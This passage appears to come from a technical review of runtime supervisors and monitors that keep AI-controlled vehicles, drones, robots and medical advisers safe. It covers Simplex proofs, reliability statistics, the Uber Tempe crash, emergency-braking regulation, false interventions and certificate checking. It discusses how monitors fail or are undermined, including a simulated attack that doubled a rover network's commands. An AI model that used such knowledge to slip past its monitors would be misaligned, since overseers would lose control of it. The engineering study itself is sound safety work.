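| 95% | 1,650 |
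| 98% | 703 |

The prior reduces the number of demands needed by a useful but modest amount, and a claim of 10⁻⁹ would still need over a billion demands at 95%. The prior helps much more in estimating whether the supervisor will ever fail in service. A supervisor with no logic faults will not fail through one however long it runs, so the probability of no such failure never falls below 95%, even over millions of demands.

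This works only if the prior is about the absence of faults. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident only that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than 10⁻³. The least favourable prior then puts the pfd at exactly 10⁻³ with 95% probability and just above it otherwise. Testing cannot distinguish the two cases, so the assessor's confidence stays at 95% however many demands the supervisor passes. Tests are informative only if there is a real possibility that the supervisor is much better than the bound, and the most credible reason to think it might be is a design that people can examine completely.

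More testing can make up for a weak prior only up to a point. In a numerical example for vehicle software, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with a prior confidence of 80%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence rises to 84.4%. Another 1,000 from an earlier setting raise it to about 89.9%, where it levels off. This limit depends on the prior assumptions as well as the amount of earlier testing.

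Bloomfield and Rushby combine CBI with bootstrapping, in which engineers justify one period of use at a time. A fleet might run for 10⁹ hours over its life but only 10⁵ hours in its first year. Given the 95% prior, 10⁴ hours of testing can support the claim for that year, and the first year's experience then supports the claim for the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving vehicles deployed in stages. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. They agree with him that early users bear more risk, but argue that this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day.

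The 95% is somebody's judgement, and CBI does not show whether it is right. It also covers only design faults, and a relay can wear out however good its design is. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, because the least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another. They also cite earlier results in which small departures from independent demands changed the answer significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when tests may be correlated, some sets of prior beliefs make the conservative confidence fall as failure-free runs accumulate, because a long run of successes may partly reflect how similar the tests were.

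### Properties that engineers can check

Bloomfield and Rushby give the basic reason for simplicity, which is that complexity causes faults and also makes the remaining ones harder to find. They do not offer a checklist. But the examples so far suggest several properties that reviewers could check before anyone spends money on a proof:

- **A short safety property over measurable quantities.** "Stay inside this polygon" and "keep the gap above the braking distance" both qualify. "Do not drive recklessly" does not, because no instrument measures recklessness.
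- **Few inputs and modes.** Ten independent on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, and a reviewer has to consider all of them or show why some cannot occur. Each input also needs its own argument about what happens when it is wrong, late or missing.
- **Bounded execution time.** Engineers need a worst-case figure, since a check that is usually fast could be slow in exactly the crowded scene where it matters. Black-Box Simplex tolerates slow checks by keeping an old plan that is still safe, but most supervisors have no such plan.
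- **Little stored state.** If the output depends only on the current readings, a test of those readings is a complete test of that case. If it depends on the last hour of readings, testers have to cover sequences, and some faults may appear only after days of running. A little memory is often unavoidable, for instance to keep the brakes on until the car has stopped.
- **A small trusted base.** This means all the code and hardware that could make the supervisor fail. It includes the operating system, the sensor drivers and the power supply, as well as the check itself.
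- **A backup that is always available.** Brakes on a road car come close. A landing site for a drone may not, and then the supervisor also has to keep track of whether one is within reach.

Counting lines of code is a poor substitute for these checks. The supervisor for a balancing pendulum can be a single line that tests whether xᵀPx is below 1, where x is a list of four measurements and P is a table of 16 numbers. A reviewer can read the line in a minute, but the safety argument depends on where the 16 numbers came from. Somebody had to model the pendulum, choose a backup controller, and run an optimisation to find a region from which the controller can recover. If the model has the wrong friction, the supervisor can be unsafe even though the line of code is the same.

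A supervisor with a simple rule can still depend on complex sensing. The rule "brake if the gap is below 12.9 m" is trivial, but another component must first calculate the gap from laser reflections. Complexity can also lie in thresholds that engineers adjusted until the trials went well, or in the rules for handing control back. A useful review therefore identifies everything the safety argument relies on and examines how each part was established.

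### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks. Intent means showing that the specification, under the stated assumptions, meets the requirements. Correctness means showing that the implementation satisfies the specification. Innocuity means showing that any part of the implementation not derived from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

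For the braking car in the previous section, the supervisor's requirement is that the car must not hit a stationary obstacle. Its specification is to read the gap and the speed every 0.1 seconds, calculate the minimum distance, and, if the gap is no larger than that distance, brake fully until the car stops.

To establish intent, engineers have to show that any car that follows this specification will stop in time. Their argument depends on the earlier assumptions about the brakes, the response time and the sensor error. If the trigger distance doesn't allow for sensor error, the car can hit the obstacle even if the code fully meets the specification.

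To establish correctness, engineers have to show that the program calculates the specified distance and acts on it in time. Suppose the sensor software rounds the gap to the nearest metre. At 10 m/s the trigger distance is about 12.9 m, so the program should brake at a true gap of 12.6 m, but the software rounds that gap to 13 m and the program does not brake. Engineers can find such mistakes by reviewing the code, testing values close to the limit, or proving the program against the specification.

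To establish innocuity, engineers examine everything in the supervisor that the requirements don't call for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that needs only a few trigonometric functions but includes the whole library they come from. In the braking supervisor, the extra part might be a logging function that writes every reading to a memory card. If the card fills up and the program waits for the write to finish, the next check comes late. Removing the function is the easiest fix, but investigators may need the log after a crash, so engineers may have to show that a failed write cannot delay the check.

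A small program helps mostly with correctness and innocuity, because there is less code to compare with the specification and less code that the specification doesn't require. Intent depends on how well people understand the car and the road, which a smaller program doesn't improve. Bloomfield and Rushby say that stating the assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the process.

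### A machine-checked proof

NASA has a reusable proof for the intent task. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues wrote the Simplex argument in PVS, an interactive theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. Their model combines continuous motion with discrete switching, and it allows for the system to drift between monitor readings, which may be up to τ seconds apart.

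The team proved a general rule once. To use it, engineers choose a switching condition M, under which the untrusted controller may keep control, and a handover condition G, from which the backup can keep the system safe. They then have to prove three things about their own system:

1. At the start, the system is safe, and M or G is true.
2. If the untrusted controller runs from a safe state, with readings at least every τ seconds, the system stays safe, and M or G is true when it stops.
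3. If the backup starts when G is true, the system stays safe for as long as the backup runs.

In the team's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop short of a wall. The untrusted controller can be anything, including a neural network, as long as its acceleration never exceeds A. The backup brakes at A. If the vehicle may travel at most 100 m and A is 4 m/s², G requires the vehicle to be within the first 50 m and moving at no more than 20 m/s. Braking from 20 m/s takes 50 m, so the vehicle stops within the 100 m.

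The team reports that the proof process was crucial in revealing how often the monitor must take a reading. With these numbers, the longest permissible interval is 5 seconds, the time the vehicle needs to reach 50 m and 20 m/s at full acceleration. If the monitor takes a reading every second, it must hand over when the vehicle reaches 32 m, because at full acceleration the vehicle could be at 50 m one second later. Someone writing the switching rule by hand could easily have set the handover point at 50 m.

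Slagel, White and colleagues apply the rule to drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. In one example, a drone meets an intruder head-on and the backup moves it sideways. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the two are still more than D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)) apart, where D is the required separation, V is the top speed of each drone, τ is the time between readings and A is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move D metres sideways. For a separation of 50 m, a top speed of 15 m/s and an acceleration of 4 m/s², the monitor has to switch before the gap closes to 230 m if it takes one reading a second, or 203 m if it takes ten. Faster monitoring lets the AI fly normally for longer, but most of the distance is needed for the manoeuvre.

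A backup can become complicated when the aircraft cannot hover. In another example, a fixed-wing drone flies in a circular area with a warning ring around it, and the backup has to turn the drone to face the centre and then fly it straight back. The ring must be wide enough for a full turn plus the distance the drone can cover between readings. The circle must also be large enough for the drone to end its turn facing the centre. The rule "stay inside the circle" is as short as Safeguard's, but its proof takes much more geometry because the drone has to keep flying.

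The proofs cover mathematical models, and Slagel and colleagues say that they do not address the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial system. Copying a formula from a proof can also introduce errors. In a third example, one drone follows another, and the printed threshold simplifies to D + V²/2A − Aτ²/2, where V is now the difference between the highest and lowest permitted speeds. This distance shrinks as the interval between readings grows, although a slower monitor should need more room. At the longest interval the paper allows, the threshold equals D, so a fast follower could break the limit straight after a reading. The cause is probably a misprint, since replacing one t² in the formula with (t − τ)² gives the correct distance. An engineer who programmed the printed version would still have an unsafe supervisor, and the correctness task is meant to catch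 this kind of error.

### Isolation on one chip

None of these proofs would help if a fault in the AI could overwrite the supervisor's memory or take its processor time. Engineers prevent this by partitioning, which means isolating the critical parts of a system so that the rest cannot interfere with them. Running the supervisor on its own computer gives the clearest separation, but a small robot may not have the space or power for a second computer.

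Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put both sides on one chip. Their team at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa used a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides a computer into virtual machines with their own processors and memory. One virtual machine runs the neural network on Linux. The other runs the safety monitor and the backup controller, and it alone can reach the motors and the sensors that the safety check uses. The network receives measurements and sends back a proposed command. The hypervisor becomes part of the trusted base, and the two sides still share a chip, so a fault in the chip could disable both. (Three of the authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.)

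The first test was a pendulum on a rotating arm, which a network with 769 parameters kept upright. The monitor calculates xᵀPx from the two angles and their rates of change. If the result reaches 1, a conventional controller takes over until the result falls below 0.1. The calculation never took more than 0.4 microseconds, and the monitoring task runs every 2 milliseconds. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the monitor switched to the conventional controller, which steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network.

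Even here the safety argument has a gap, because the monitor checks only the current state and a bad command could take the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues state that a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. They left the prediction out because timing was tight and resources were limited, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The last two reasons make an accident unlikely but do not prove it impossible. They also checked the region by sampling points on its boundary while varying the model by 5%. They found no unsafe points but acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

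The second test used the same model of rover as *Safe-ROS*. A network steered the rover along a corridor of about 20 m with two turns, using laser distance readings. The supervisor reduces up to 300,000 laser points per scan to three distances, one ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. It limits the rover to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone and 1 m/s in a middle zone, and stops it in the inner zone until a person allows it to continue. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan.

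The rover's rule looks at least as simple as the pendulum's, but the rest of its supervisor is much less so:

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Check | One formula on four numbers | Three distances compared with three zones |
| Source of the limits | Optimisation on a model of the pendulum | Braking trials in the corridor |
| Software under the supervisor | Small real-time operating system | Cut-down Ubuntu Linux, with robot middleware and ready-made sensor and motor programs |
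| Processor cores for the trusted side | 1 | 2 |

Nesti and colleagues chose Linux because it supports the laser scanner and other equipment. They report that the middleware sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is intricate. A reviewer who wanted high confidence that there are no faults would have to check the three comparisons, which would be the smallest part of the work, and then either examine all of that software or show that it cannot affect the stop command.

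The side zones also make the safety argument depend on the AI. The corridor is only about 2 m wide, and cautious zones would have stopped the rover too often, so the team made them smaller. They justify this partly by noting that the network's output layer cannot command more than 1 m/s. The team's own simulated attack removed that limit by doubling the network's commands. The rover weaved along the corridor at up to 2 m/s, the supervisor slowed it several times, and it reached the end without a collision. The reported run is encouraging but provides little evidence about the supervisor's pfd at the higher speed.

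## Where do simple supervisors fall short?

The proofs in the previous sections assume that the supervisor receives accurate information and that its backup makes the situation safer. Both assumptions are hard to justify on a public road, because a car's supervisor has to detect what is around the car, and braking can itself cause a crash.

### Hazards that the supervisor cannot perceive

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI driver into a perception system, which builds a model of the car's surroundings, and an action system, which uses the model to plan. Engineers can prove that a check on the planned actions, such as a safe-distance check, is correct. But if the check uses the same model as the planner, and the model omits a pedestrian, the check will approve a command to drive into the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that engineers may be able to verify such a check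 but cannot assure it.

A model can also be wrong about an object that the sensors have detected. In March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, gives the system's classifications of her second by second. The distances below are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

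| Time before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 50 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
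| 2.6 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 s | 46 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was moving across the road. It treated anything in the "other" class as stationary, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

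The car was travelling at about 44 mph. With the 7 m/s² of braking that Uber's software allowed, it needed about 28 m to stop, so it could have avoided the collision by braking no later than roughly 1.5 seconds before impact. Until then, the model placed the woman outside the car's path, so even a fully verified check of the safe-distance rule would have let the car continue if it used the same model.

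One reply is to give the supervisor its own, cruder perception. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a safety system that doesn't classify objects and surrounds each one with a conservative "safety box". But the box has to allow for movement. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 2 m in the time this car needed to begin braking before an impact. If the supervisor allowed 2 m of sideways movement around every object, it would also brake for cars driving normally in the next lane, which might pass only 1.5 m away.

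The supervisor could use a smaller box if it tracked each object's motion. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor observes that Uber's design did not allow for a rule that reacts to anything on a collision course, whatever its class. Such a rule needs reliable positions over time, which is more than a single distance reading but much less than full recognition. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed.

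The car already had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which used its own radar and camera, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the AI was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies, and that the brake module could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is weak evidence about that night, but the system would have had another chance to detect her. After the crash, Uber made the system available during automated driving, which suggests that engineering work could have resolved the conflict.

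Volvo's system was off, so the human operator was the last safeguard. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator being distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### Harms that nobody can measure in time

A supervisor for a car has a physical event to prevent, but in medicine there may be no measurement that separates a safe action from a harmful one before the harm occurs. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) studied a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. The model learned through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise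 a reward.

The best treatment for sepsis is still unclear, so nobody can define the full set of unsafe doses for a supervisor to block. Monitoring the patient's condition doesn't solve this, because by the time a patient gets worse, the drug is already in the body, and the cause may be the disease rather than the dose.

Jia and colleagues focus on one hazard that engineers can specify, a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. An extrinsic control (one outside the AI component) could limit how much the dose changes at each step. This simple, AI-agnostic supervisor would stop a dangerous jump, but a bad model could still reach the wrong dose in small steps, and the limit might hold back a large increase for a patient whose blood pressure had collapsed.

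The team chose an intrinsic control, a change to the AI component itself. They redesigned the model to meet safety requirements on sudden dose changes, then evaluated whether it met them. An intrinsic control can use the same patient data as the rest of the model, so it can in principle distinguish cases that a fixed limit treats alike. But the safety argument now depends on the model's design and training, and engineers have to renew the evidence whenever they retrain it.

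Jia and colleagues also restricted the model to giving advice. A doctor proposes doses, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. This seems the best available reply, because the doctor forms an opinion before the model can influence it. But it takes up a clinician's time, and a doctor who doesn't know the best dose can't reliably detect every bad one. The researchers chose this order partly to study automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. They suggest that hospitals could later drop the doctor's initial proposal if confidence in the model grows, but this would remove the more independent part of the check.

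### Crude and late interventions

Automatic emergency braking is probably the most familiar supervisor on the road. It warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Some versions use learned perception, so the evidence on these braking systems covers more than conventional supervisors, but their main intervention is the same.

In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph if a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would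 save at least 360 lives a year.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in the agency's preliminary tests, systems on 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 m to stop from 31 mph but 55 m from 62 mph, so at high speed its sensors must identify the obstacle from much further away.

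NHTSA's administrator said that automatic emergency braking already "prevents countless crashes" but had not progressed as much as expected, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the mandate's delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group may well be right that earlier adoption would save lives. But as with Auto GCAS, a system well worth having for human operators may still be too unreliable to carry the safety claim for an AI.

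Emergency braking also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories.

When the system brakes without a reason, it can create a hazard behind the vehicle:

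- TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025) describes an investigation covering 295,125 Hondas. Investigators had reviewed 475 reports of unexpected braking, three of them involving crashes. Honda said that some customers may have misunderstood the system, and that its technicians could not reproduce the fault.
- Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* covers a recall of more than 6,000 trucks. A software fault made the system assume that the radar was mounted further to the left than it was, so it could mistake objects in the left lane for obstacles ahead. Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the fault.
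- The same article describes an investigation into Freightliner and Western Star trucks, with hundreds of reports of false braking, including 24 crashes and one death. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article on the proposed delay, adds that some of the Freightliner trucks came to a complete stop in the traffic lane.

Because these are reports and allegations, they don't give a rate of false braking, but they do show that stopping is not always a safe backup. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², and a loaded truck follows 40 m behind at the same speed. The car stops in 39 m, so the truck has 79 m in which to stop. If the truck's driver takes one second to react and the truck brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 87.5 m and hits the car. If the car also brakes at 5 m/s², the truck can stop in time, but the car needs another 23 m of clear road ahead.

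A stopped vehicle can also endanger people who are not behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents, reported by San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A supervisor that can only stop the vehicle cannot deal with this danger.

The natural remedy is to intervene earlier and more gently. Findings on Tesla's "phantom braking" support the idea that gentler interventions do less harm. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph on highways without stopping, and that NHTSA closed the case partly because the hazard was low. These events came from driver-assistance functions such as cruise control, not from emergency braking, but the effect on the traffic behind should be similar. However, a supervisor that intervenes earlier has to predict further ahead, so more of its predictions will be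 wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby also give an argument for late intervention. A car can get into danger in many ways, but in the last second there are only a few possible responses, mainly braking and swerving. A simple guard might therefore be acceptable without recognising how the danger arose. Engineers would still have to show that it always chooses an appropriate response and carries it out.

### False interventions

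A supervisor's intervention is false if the primary channel was not about to cause harm. Even an accurate supervisor can make far more false interventions than justified ones, because hazardous decisions are rare.

Suppose an AI driver makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and one in 100,000 is hazardous. The supervisor detects 99% of the hazardous decisions and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 hours, the expected numbers are:

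| | Hazardous decisions | Safe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervenes | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Supervisor does not intervene | 1 | About 9.99 million |

The supervisor makes about one false intervention an hour but only one justified intervention every 101 hours, so roughly one intervention in a hundred is justified. Better detection would hardly change this, since even a supervisor that caught every hazardous decision would make only one more justified intervention every 10,000 hours. For half the interventions to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

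The supervisor can also do more harm than good. If every hazardous decision would have caused a crash, the supervisor prevents 99 crashes in those 10,000 hours. If about one false intervention in a hundred causes a crash, the supervisor causes about 100. Severity matters too, since a minor rear-end collision does less harm than running over a pedestrian.

Frequent false interventions put pressure on designers and users to weaken the supervisor or switch it off. The corridor rover's smaller side zones are one example. Uber responded to the same problem with "action suppression", which delayed braking for one second after the system detected an emergency, while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. In the Tempe crash, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and took up almost all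 the remaining time.

Waiting for a second reading is sometimes reasonable. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce a supervisor's false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million if errors in successive readings were independent, but they often are not. For example, truck drivers told NHTSA about false braking triggered by the shadows of overpasses, and such a shadow will probably look much the same a tenth of a second later.

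The primary channel can also learn to avoid triggering the supervisor. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a self-driving car may have to reject a safe, efficient manoeuvre because the emergency system would react to it. For example, the AI might correctly recognise an empty cardboard box that the car can drive over, while the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest that another AI layer could reduce such demands on the emergency system, but that layer would need its own perception.

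### When the untrusted region is complicated

Another way to reduce false interventions is to intervene only where the AI is unreliable. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) discusses an active-monitor design in which engineers identify the inputs for which the AI cannot be trusted, and a highly assured monitor decides whether to use the AI's output. But if the region containing those inputs is complex, the monitor becomes complex too.

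If a landing network is unreliable only in winds above 10 m/s, the monitor needs one wind sensor and one comparison. If its reliability instead depends on an irregular combination of wind, light, height, speed and surface, dividing each of these into ten ranges gives 100,000 combinations. Engineers then need to justify a decision for each one or find a simpler rule that covers them. If a different network fails on people pushing bicycles at night, its monitor has to recognise them in the same conditions, which is the task the network was bad at.

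Engineers can simplify the monitor by making it exclude a larger, simpler region that contains all the unreliable inputs. For example, if the network fails only in crosswinds above 10 m/s on wet ground, the monitor could exclude all winds above 10 m/s. This keeps the monitor assurable, but it also takes control away from the AI in many conditions that the AI could have handled.

Fenn and colleagues raise a related objection to designs that reduce safety margins when the risk seems low. These designs are safe only if the system correctly identifies its current situation, which is the perception problem again. The argument becomes circular if the supervisor relies on perception to decide how much to trust perception.

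### Specialised guards and restricted environments

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is permitted to operate. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing it into smaller micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. In traffic, a car's guard could use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it could look further ahead using cameras with conventional image processing, and slow the car. Each guard could then be simple, with fewer false alarms and less abrupt interventions than a single guard covering all roads.

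This needs a detector that selects the right guard. If the detector selects the wrong guard with probability e, the overall pfd is

(1 − e)p + eq

where p is the pfd of the right guard and q is the pfd of the wrong one. Suppose p is 10⁻⁵, e is 10⁻³, and the wrong guard always fails, so that q is 1. The overall pfd is then about 10⁻³, and almost all of it comes from the detector. Making the guards themselves better would achieve very little.

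Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that it might not need AI. That is plausible if the detector only has to tell a highway from a city street with a map, but less so if it has to recognize fog, roadworks or a highway that has just become a traffic jam. Engineers also have to assure several guards and every switch between them. Fenn and colleagues identify similar drawbacks in aviation designs that send different inputs to different channels. The selection logic needs high assurance, and if one channel fails, the system loses its function for the inputs that channel handles.

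Restricting the environment is often the strongest reply, because it can remove hazards so the supervisor doesn't have to perceive them. But the restriction has to match the hazard. Uber allowed its system to drive only on mapped routes and at no more than 45 mph. The software enforced the map limits, and operators were responsible for following the weather restrictions. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but pedestrians could still cross in the middle of the road.

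Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track. It doesn't need sophisticated perception to recognise cyclists and other traffic, so a much simpler guard may be enough. But the operator has to pay for the track, and the bus can't go anywhere else. The safety argument also has to cover the barriers around the track, with evidence about how often people or animals get past them.

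## When can the supervisor itself use AI?

Few operators can give every vehicle its own track, and on an open road a supervisor may have to recognise far more than a radar reading shows or apply a rule too complicated to write by hand. Machine learning can help with both, but its effect on the safety claim depends on what engineers use it for. The table lists the options from least to most reliant on machine learning.

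| What the AI does | What engineers must assure | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to design a rule, which then runs without AI | The finished rule | The same claims as for any conventional supervisor |
| Proposes an action, with evidence that a small program checks | The checking program and its sensor data | No action passes without valid evidence |
| Turns a few numbers into a decision, using a small network | The network, by formal proof | Stated properties hold for every input in a stated range |
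| Detects objects, while a conventional rule decides | How often and how badly the detection fails | An error rate in conditions like those of the tests |
| Makes the whole judgement | The judgement, including what counts as unsafe | An error rate for one version, in conditions like those of the tests |

The last column contains different kinds of guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that are formal under an abstraction, robust under a bounded disturbance, or empirical on hardware, and warns against putting them all under one unqualified safety label. A supervisor with a proven braking rule and a tested camera has a formal guarantee for the rule and an empirical one for the camera, so its overall claim can be no stronger than the one for the camera.

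### Learning at design time

Engineers can use AI to design the supervisor, then remove the AI before the system runs. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes an example from NASA and Boeing. A neural network uses cameras on an aircraft's wings to estimate how far the taxiing aircraft is from the centre line of the runway, and a simple controller steers by that estimate. A monitor can hand control to a fallback if the aircraft strays too far from the line, but someone has to set the limit.

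A tool called SYSAI runs a flight simulator from many starting positions and fits a statistical model to the results. It uses the model to choose the next runs, concentrating on the border between success and failure. With a limit of 30 feet from the centre line, almost every run failed. With 40 feet, about half succeeded, and with 50 feet, they all did. Aircraft that started to the left of the line did much better than those that started to the right, possibly because of a problem with the training data, the camera position or the controller.

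The limits then go into R2U2, a monitor that checks rules about how values change over time. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts for more than 10 seconds. SYSAI plays no part once the aircraft is moving, so engineers have to prove only that the finished rule is safe, regardless of how they found it.

He and colleagues present initial results and do not have such a proof. Their limits depend on the simulator's accuracy, and a limit that every run satisfies might still let the aircraft leave the runway. The limits also apply to the network's own outputs, so if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line, a monitor that checks only those outputs will not detect the error. R2U2 can also take data from redundant sensors, and an AI-agnostic version would have to rely on those.

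Engineers can sometimes check a learned rule completely. Suppose they train a decision tree on simulated drives of the braking car from earlier. If the tree reaches each decision after at most four yes-or-no questions, it has at most 16 branches, and a reviewer can check them all. One branch might let the AI continue whenever the speed is at most 12 m/s and the gap is more than 15 m. The worst case in that branch is a speed of 12 m/s with a gap of just over 15 m. This is unsafe because the distance rule requires about 17.8 m at that speed, so the engineers raise the branch's gap limit to 18 m. Once every branch passes, they can freeze the tree and treat it as a conventional rule. This works because they already have a formula to check the tree against. Without one, they could trust the tree only as far as they trust the simulated drives.

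Language models can do this kind of design work too. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a language model proposes numerical parameters for a spacecraft controller and for a certificate of the controller's performance. A verifier checks the certificate, and the search keeps the candidates with the best certified results. The language model chooses only these numbers and does not write or change any code. The controller that flies is an explicit formula, so a review board can examine both why it must work and whether it worked in simulation.

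### Answers that come with a certificate

Engineers can keep the same split between proposing and checking while the system runs. The AI proposes an action and supplies a certificate, which is evidence of safety, and a small conventional program checks it. The AI does not have to be reliable, because an unsafe action should have no valid certificate. *Planning to Stop* (2026) applies this idea to robots that must stop safely at a goal, and groups it with proof-carrying code and Certified Control, an architecture for autonomous vehicles.

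Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who wants two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 may have to try dozens of candidates, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, regardless of where the answer came from. The Black-Box Simplex architecture uses the same principle. Finding a safe route for 12 robots is hard, but simulating a proposed route is fairly easy, and the check requires no proof beyond the route itself.

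A certificate can even help with perception. Suppose a car's laser scanner returns thousands of points, including some from raindrops. The AI selects points on the road surface and submits them as evidence that the lane is clear. The checker confirms that the points are genuine scanner readings, that they lie on the road, and that they cover the lane up to the braking distance with no hole wider than 20 cm. A pedestrian blocks the laser and leaves a hole in the road points behind her. Even if the AI fails to notice her, it cannot fill that hole, because no genuine points exist there, so the checker protects her without having to recognize pedestrians. It would not protect against a glass panel that lets the laser through, or a pole thinner than 20 cm.

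The checker's assumptions become part of the safety claim. The guarantee in *Planning to Stop* covers a finite sequence of movements over a stated period. It holds for a real robot only if the calculated bounds on the robot's position are valid, the robot makes progress, and its controller meets the certificate's assumptions. A certified brake lets the robot abort safely but does not ensure that it reaches its destination.

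Many safety judgements have no certificate. Some, such as "this is the right dose for this patient with sepsis", can't be stated precisely enough to certify. Others are about the future, and no sensor reading can establish that nobody will step out from behind a parked van. An AI that detects a cyclist in a camera image can mark the relevant pixels for the checker to examine. If the AI reports no cyclist, the checker has to search the whole image itself, which is the original perception task.

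Requiring certificates can also cause false interventions. If the road is wet and reflects the laser poorly, the AI may be unable to certify a lane that is clear, and the car will brake. A checker protects against wrong answers from the AI, but the car is useful only if the AI can usually find a certificate in time.

### Small networks and formal proof

Some decisions need a network at runtime but depend on only a few numbers. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

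Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. They set out to prove properties for every input in a range.

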